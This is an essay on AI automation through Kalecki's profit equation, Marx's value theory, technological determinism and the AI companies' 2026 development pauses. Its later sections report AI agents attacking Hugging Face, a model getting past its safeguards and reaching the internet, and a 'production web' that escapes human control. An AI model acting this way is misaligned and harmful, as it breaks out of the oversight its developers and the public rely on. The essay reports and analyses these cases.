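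Individual owners could still be ruined. Kalecki divides the economy into three departments, which make investment goods, goods for owners and goods for workers. The table uses invented figures and counts each department together with its suppliers.

| Department | Sales | Wages | Profit | Sales without wage earners | Profit without wage earners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment goods | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
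| Goods for owners | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Goods for workers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Firms that sell to workers start with a profit of 50, because workers in the other two departments spend their wages of 50 on these firms' goods. Without wage earners, a discount supermarket has no customers, while the profits of a company that makes chips for data centres double. Someone who owned a share of every company would end up with the same total profit. But people who live on wages account for a large part of household spending, so a sudden switch would bankrupt many firms, and probably some of the banks that had lent to them.

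The equation also doesn't guarantee that owners will keep spending. They can decide how much to invest and consume, but not how much to earn. If they all cut investment from 60 to 20, their profits fall from 100 to 60. Kalecki returned to this problem in a 1967 paper on Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) explains that Tugan-Baranovsky's economy can in principle keep growing as long as capitalists put all their savings into new capital goods. In practice, firms that expect poor sales delay investing, and if enough of them do, the delay itself causes poor sales.

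Luxemburg's argument seems stronger if it is about too little investment rather than too little consumption, which is how *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) reads it. She was wrong to claim that owners could not buy the surplus from each other, but she had reason to doubt that they always would.

### Milanovic's second sector

The economist Branko Milanovic applies both arguments to AI in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026). He thinks capitalism could not survive if automated firms were the whole economy, but that their profits could be high if a labour-intensive sector grew alongside them. He has in mind nurses, bartenders, coaches, outstanding cooks and teachers who are better than AI.

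His reasoning about profit relies on Marx's claim that competition equalises profit rates. Suppose sector A is highly automated, sector B relies on human work, and each has a total capital of 200.

| Sector | Constant capital (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Profit on its own | Profit at a common rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, automated | 190 | 10 | 10 | 10 (5%) | 80 (40%) |
| B, labour-intensive | 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 (75%) | 80 (40%) |

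Investors would rather earn 75% than 5%, so they move money from A to B. As B expands, its prices fall, while A's rise because less capital goes into it. This continues until both sectors earn the same rate, which is the total surplus value of 160 divided by the total capital of 400. In Marx's accounting, A's owners then receive 70 of the surplus value that B's workers produced.

If this were correct, the owners of AI would depend on workers they had never hired, and their profits would depend on how many such workers there were. If sector B were a tenth of the size in the table, with the same proportions, the common rate would fall to about 11%. But a large labour-intensive sector exists only if enough people want human services and can pay for them, however much the owners need one.

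Milanovic also argues that mainstream economists should expect profits to disappear under full automation. If nobody earns a wage, he writes, it is unclear who could buy the output, so profits would approach zero unless governments redistributed a lot of money. Kalecki's equation shows that this doesn't follow, because profits approach zero only if owners also stop consuming and investing. A reader made the same objection in a comment on Milanovic's post. Owners could stop for a while, for instance if automation bankrupted consumer businesses and frightened investors. The demand argument is therefore a good reason to expect a slump during rapid automation, but not to think that capitalism needs wage earners to exist.

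The reader added that owners' spending could also pay for the human services that Milanovic expects to grow. Many of the nurses, cooks and bartenders he has in mind would then earn their living by serving the rich, much as Ricardo's displaced workers might have become servants.

### Would people keep paying for human work?

Milanovic thinks people will value a human ice-skater more than an equally beautiful artificial one. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, asks in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) whether such preferences could keep the labour share high. He calls a good "human-intrinsic" if human work is part of what people want from it, as with a live concert.

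Trammell begins with an example in which even a mild preference is enough. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes, L is the amount of human work, and e is about 2.718. Machines alone can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human work can never add more than 1. But robots can multiply, whereas each person can supply only so much work. In a competitive market, the price of each good reflects how much satisfaction one more unit brings. If the amount of human work stays at 1 per person, the formula gives these results:

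| Machine-made goods per person | Satisfaction from one more unit of machine-made goods | Satisfaction from one more unit of human work | Share of spending on human work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Someone with a warehouse full of machine-made goods benefits very little from having more of them, so she spends nearly all her money on concerts and other human services. Labour's share of income then rises because machines have become so productive.

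Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, partly because human services take up the customer's time. Going to a concert takes an evening as well as money, and machines may offer better ways to spend the evening. He notes that many passengers already prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to an Uber with a human driver, and he doubts that rich passengers would take the Uber even if it were free.

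Things other than human work will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and minerals. Armies, advertisers and lawyers may keep buying machines however many they have, because they need to outdo their rivals. Very rich people may compete over who owns the most capital. Trammell writes that two such people could, in principle, drive the labour share to zero once machines can build machines without human help.

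New products could have the same effect. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as competitors brought out other drinks. AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

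Trammell cites a study by Hubmer (2023) that supports part of each view. Richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, so labour is a luxury in that sense. Yet labour's share of US income fell as the country got richer, because people kept finding new uses for capital.

Trammell says his arguments vary in rigour and accepts that he may be wrong. People still spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, although computers play better. Another reader of Milanovic's post worries that such tastes may fade, because people acquired them when humans made nearly everything. Children who grow up with AI-generated music and stories may not care whether a person made them.

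Even if Trammell is wrong about the labour share, a high share would not restore workers' leverage over production. In one version of his model, people are needed only for consumption, while robots build more robots. If each robot could build 0.3 new robots a year and a tenth of all robots wore out annually, a fleet of 1,000 robots that did nothing else would grow by 200 in a year. If every singer and ice-skater went on strike, the owners would lose that entertainment, but the fleet would keep growing. Trammell also raises the possibility that most of the money paid to workers would go to a few stars.

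### Could an AGI count as a worker?

Some Marxists have asked whether AGI might itself create value. If it could, the profit argument would fail even on Marx's terms. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff take the possibility seriously and question whether the abilities that Marx considered uniquely human really are. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), they draw on animal studies and on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that AGI could leave humanity behind as "outdated hardware" for running capitalism, and they think that only a communist revolution could prevent this. They consider Bastani, Mason, and Srnicek and Williams too optimistic about taking over capitalist technology.

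Ian Wright, in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut in 2021, also concluded that advanced AI would eventually create value. He argued that people create value because they are inventive and adaptable, which machines so far are not. Peter Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Wright has misread Marx. In Marx's theory, surplus value comes from wage labour, which is a social relation and not a talent, so a slave produces no surplus value even if he is as inventive as a wage earner. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time, and it transformed industry, but in Marx's sense only his paid work at the patent office contributed to profit.

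Ross tests this by imagining a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four of them on its own upkeep and reproduction, and makes a widget in the other six. He argues that because the robot costs nothing to produce, competition would push the price of a widget to zero, leaving the owner with plenty of widgets but no profit.

But the owner could instead use those six hours to build more robots. He would make widgets only if they brought in at least as much as the extra robots would, so the price of widgets would not fall to zero as long as extra robots were worth having. Robots also need metal, energy and space, and whoever owns those can charge for them.

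On Ross's view of wage labour, AGI's status would depend on law rather than intelligence. An AGI that belonged to a company would be a machine or a slave. If it had the right to make contracts and own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, it could sell its labour power and might then count as a worker. Its status would hardly affect people's leverage, because the owners would have an income without hiring any humans in either case. If AGI created no value, Marxists could say that capitalism had ended, but that would not make the people left without wages any better off.

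### Firms that trade with each other

Kalecki's equation implies that owners as a group don't need wage earners as customers, so demand alone gives them no lasting reason to keep other people solvent. It also implies that paying people may cost owners less than they fear. Suppose nobody earns a wage and the government taxes owners 50 to pay everyone else a basic income. The recipients spend all of it, so profits before tax rise from 100 to 150. After tax the owners still have 100, provided they consume and invest as much as before.

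This works only while some machines are idle. Once every machine is in use, the goods people buy have to come out of the owners' consumption or investment. Owners might therefore support such payments in a slump and oppose them in a boom, when they want the same land and energy for new data centres.

In a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web", an economy that needs even less from people. Companies first adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it take over management. Highly automated companies can negotiate and deliver faster than others, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually mining, construction, energy and robot manufacturing supply each other in a closed loop. No person understands the whole system well enough to control it, and it gradually uses up resources that people need to survive,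 such as farmland and drinking water.

In Kalecki's terms, such an economy could have investment of 100, no consumption and profits of 100. A mine sells copper to a chip maker, the chip maker supplies a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. This is Tugan-Baranovsky's economy without its last worker and without any consumption by capitalists. Bukharin objected that such production is pointless, but that would not stop Critch and Russell's companies, because each buys only what helps it grow. People could still interrupt the loop if they had enough control, for example if shareholders insisted on dividends and spent them. Shortages of minerals and energy would slow the loop, but would also make it compete with people for whatever was left.

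Today's economy is far from a closed loop, since most production still ends in something that a household or a government uses. As more sales went to other automated firms and to the rich, owners would have less and less reason to keep ordinary people solvent. Economists could watch for this shift in the tables that statistical agencies already publish of what industries sell to each other and to households. A boom in data centres alone would not show it, because many data centres serve companies that sell to ordinary consumers.

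## Does competition make the outcome inevitable?

In Critch and Russell's scenario, companies automate because faster rivals would otherwise take their business. Marx explained mechanisation in much the same way, and critics call both arguments technologically determinist. The label covers three different claims:

1. Technology shapes society. People who work with steam engines will organise their work, and perhaps their politics, differently from people who work with hand tools.
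2. Competition settles which technologies and institutions spread. Firms and states that use the more effective ones win business or wars, and the others copy them or fail.
3. Nothing anyone does can change where society ends up.

Competition leads to a fixed result only if nobody can change the rules under which firms or states compete. Similarly, someone can believe that railways transformed Britain and still think that Parliament could have chosen to own them.

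### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

The best-known evidence for calling Marx a determinist is a line in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), his attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill gives you one with industrial capitalists.

Later in the same chapter, however, Marx says that capitalists came before steam power. He traces the first large workshops to growing overseas markets, to American gold and silver, and to people who had lost their living when landlords turned fields into pasture or feudal lords disbanded their retinues. Merchants gathered these people under one roof. Machinery "properly so-called" arrived only at the end of the eighteenth century. He adds that a machine is merely a productive force, like the ox that pulls a plough, whereas the workshop is a social relation.

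G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) is the most careful defence of the determinist reading. Cohen argued that productive forces, meaning tools, materials, skill and knowledge, tend to grow throughout history because people face scarcity and are clever enough to find better methods and sensible enough to keep them. In his account, the level of these forces explains who owns what. Forms of ownership that help production grow tend to last, and those that hold it back eventually give way. Cohen compared this to saying that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Classes still fight, but in the long run the class that can make best use of the available technology wins.

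Other Marxists treat class struggle as the main cause. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that the plagues of the fourteenth century made labour scarce all over Europe, but peasants in the west used the scarcity to escape serfdom, while lords in much of the east later imposed it more harshly. Brenner attributed the difference to how well each side could organise. Cohen could answer that eastern serfdom ended too, in the nineteenth century. That is a fair reply about the direction of history, but generations of eastern peasants lived under serfdom before it ended.

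Erik Olin Wright, whose curve of employers' interests appeared earlier, made a different objection with the philosopher Andrew Levine in 1980. They argued that a class may have a strong interest in replacing an economic system and still lack the capacity to do it. Cohen therefore needed a reason to think that a class with that interest would also develop the capacity.

### Why a reluctant owner mechanises

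Marx's own explanation for mechanisation in *Capital* relies on what he called the coercive laws of competition. In one of his examples, a worker earns 60 pence a day and makes 12 articles. Materials and wear cost 6 pence per article, so each one costs the owner 11 pence, and he sells it for 12. Then somebody finds a method that lets a worker make 24 a day, which cuts the cost of each to 8½ pence.

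| Price of the article | Daily profit per worker, old method | Daily profit per worker, new method |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 pence, before anyone cuts the price | 12 | 84 |
| 10 pence, when the first owner undercuts his rivals | −12 | 36 |
| 9 pence, when every owner uses the new method | −24 | 12 |

The first owner triples his profit even after cutting his price. An owner who keeps the old method now loses money on every article, however much he prefers it or cares about his workers. Once every owner has switched, they make exactly what they made at the start, unless the new method has also made the goods that workers live on cheaper. Nobody can go back, because the new price of 9 pence doesn't cover the cost of the old method.

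Marx applied the same reasoning to working hours, but there he also recorded a case in which a law relieved the pressure of competition. In 1863, 26 firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's work. They deplored the existing hours but said that no agreement among manufacturers could change them. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year. Competition had forced the firms to work children that long only while the law allowed all of them to do so.

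### When the pressure binds

Proponents of the AI disempowerment argument make the same claim about human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that don't. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares the first kind of company to a clothing firm that uses only manual looms. It treats the process as a form of evolution in which AI systems differ, firms copy some more than others, and the most copied come to dominate whether or not they are good for people. But the paper also proposes steps to counter this selection, which would be pointless if the result were certain.

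The strength of the competitive pressure depends on what oversight costs and how much a firm can afford. Suppose a bank pays people to check every loan its AI approves, which costs it $4 a loan more than its rivals spend. If it makes $50 on a loan before paying for the checks, it can continue indefinitely and may win customers who like them. If competition has reduced that profit to $3, it has to stop checking or leave the business. A rule requiring every bank to check its loans would add the same $4 to everyone's costs and drive nobody out, provided foreign banks had to obey it too.

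In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, argued that whether determinists are right depends largely on scale. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years will see people argue over machines and choose between them. Someone who compares whole societies over centuries will see much less of this, because competition has removed many of the choices that left a society poor or weak. Dafoe called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. On this view, Noble's study of machine tools and Cohen's theory of history can both be sound, since they describe different scales.

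The pressure also varies with how exposed a society is to rivals. Japan's Tokugawa rulers let their firearms fall far behind Europe's for two centuries. This did them little harm while no foreign power threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe extended the argument to states in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), where "anarchy" means the lack of a world government. They argue that rivalry between states limits how each can organise itself internally, and that technology affects which forms of organisation can compete. This helps to explain why mass armies and broad citizenship spread together in Tilly's history. It also suggests that democracies owe part of their success to a period when loyal soldiers and educated workers made states stronger, and that this could change. A government that wanted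 to keep people in its army and ministries for their own sake would then have to consider whether a rival that automated those jobs could defeat it.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure on states rises and falls. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, in two hundred years of data, that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. A few companies in the United States and China currently lead in AI. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the leading developers, although this concentration does not make the governments trust each other.

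### Is full automation already decided?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come closest to claiming that nothing anyone does will matter. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that flows into a valley whatever stands in its way, and argue that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order and cannot refuse the most useful ones.

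Part of their evidence is that inventors who had never heard of each other have often made the same discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet by 1519 both had irrigation, currency and standing armies.

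Barnett and his co-authors also examine technologies that people have tried to stop. They think nuclear power is a poor test, because countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They accept the worldwide restraint on human cloning as an exception, but a weak one, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that replaces workers would bring benefits at once. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

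This is a good argument that somebody will build such machines if they are possible, but we can infer much less from it about what happens next. Bell's telephone became a private near-monopoly in the United States and a public service in most of Europe. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues themselves concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. These concessions matter a great deal for workers' leverage, because a delay gives workers more time to bargain while employers still need them.

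The Mechanize essay also argues that full automation would be good and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company racing to automate work benefits if potential opponents think resistance is useless. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in this kind of determinism. If enough voters believe a technology is unavoidable, they won't ask for a vote on it, which makes the technology more likely to be adopted.

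Drago answered Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies ahead of others. He also has a company, Workshop Labs, so both sides have a stake in the debate. But his reply shows that a person can accept that the incentives behind the intelligence curse are real without thinking they make the outcome inevitable.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson make the fullest case that the outcome is a choice. They argue that the same scientific knowledge can produce tools that replace workers or tools that make them more useful, and that the result depends on who has the power to decide. Taxes, for example, can favor machines. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that the United States taxes work at about 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose an employer pays $100 for a day's work, of which the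 worker keeps $75, and a machine that does the same work costs $80 before tax. A 5% tax raises the machine's cost to $84, so the employer buys it, even though the worker would be cheaper if neither were taxed. Taxing both at the same rate would keep her in work without making production less efficient.

Their case is persuasive for machines that are slightly better than people, which probably describes much of the automation so far. It weakens as the machines get cheaper. If the machine cost $10, the government would need a tax of 900% to make the employer indifferent between the machine and a worker, and firms in other countries could sell the same product for a fraction of the price. Under full substitution, keeping people in production would be an expensive political decision that a country would have to sustain every year despite foreign competition. The country could still decide who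 owns the machines and who receives the income, and competition constrains those decisions much less.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The coercive laws of competition seem to have changed the policy of a company that had promised to resist them.

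In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for the means to pace development. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies, unlike racing drivers, had no formal agreement.

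In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that this strategy also leads others to race. Also in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

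On 30 November Anthropic said it would start the main training of its next model in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, but that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to making them safer and is moving more than 100 other employees.

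Outsiders cannot verify most of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors". But the post accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

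These events are hard to reconcile with the view that no firm can ever slow down. In Marx's example, the owner with the new method could raise his price a little or shorten the working day and still make money, while his rivals could not. Companies with a lead in AI seem to have similar room to be cautious, but it is limited. The announced delays last weeks or months, and it is too early to say whether either company will lose its position as a result.

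Both companies also want rules that bind their rivals. OpenAI wants common standards so that firms that take more time over safety do not fall behind. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on the most advanced developers, and says only law can ensure that everyone complies. The Staffordshire potters made much the same argument in 1863. A private agreement might be illegal, because rivals who agree to slow down together could look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, does not think the industry needs to slow down.

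A law in one country would not end the competition between states that MacInnes and colleagues describe. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Nobody has yet tested whether the American and Chinese governments could reach one, so the pauses provide little evidence about competition between states, which may be the pressure that matters most.

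AI companies slowed down because they feared cyberattacks, stolen models and systems that nobody could control. None of the measures they announced limits how many people a customer may replace with the models already on sale. The dockworkers' contract restricts such replacement more directly than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did this year.

Competition may not be the only reason people hand over control. Lotz writes that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to pass authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. If developers acted on that expectation, ending the race would not be enough to keep people in charge.

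### Who would be left to stop it

Marx could believe that competition forced every owner to mechanise without losing hope for workers, because he thought the same process was producing the people who would end it. Near the end of *Capital*, he writes that capitalist production itself disciplines, unites and organises the working class. Kautsky concluded from this that socialists could be patient, and in 1893 he called the German Social Democrats a revolutionary party but not one that makes revolutions. Socialists who lost a strike in 1890 could reasonably expect their union to be larger by 1910.

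In the AI argument, competition pushes companies and governments to replace the people who might have stopped automation. Every company that replaces its staff leaves fewer people who can strike, and every government that automates its police and tax offices leaves fewer who can refuse an order. Levine and Wright objected to Cohen that people can have an interest in changing an economy without the capacity to change it. The objection applies more strongly here, because nearly everyone would lose that capacity as their interest in change grew.

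If Marx was right, a movement that fails now will get a better chance later. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that waiting weakens citizens' position, so while employers and governments still need citizens, citizens should secure ownership, legal rights and limits on automated force. At that stage, though, the danger will look exaggerated and many people will see no reason to act.

The AI companies' own employees are an early case. The 1,100 employees who called in July for a slower pace have unusual leverage, because their skills are scarce and the companies cannot yet build the next model without them. Business Standard reports that AI is beginning to contribute to the research that produces more capable systems. An Anthropic rule delays each new model's use in that research by 14 days.
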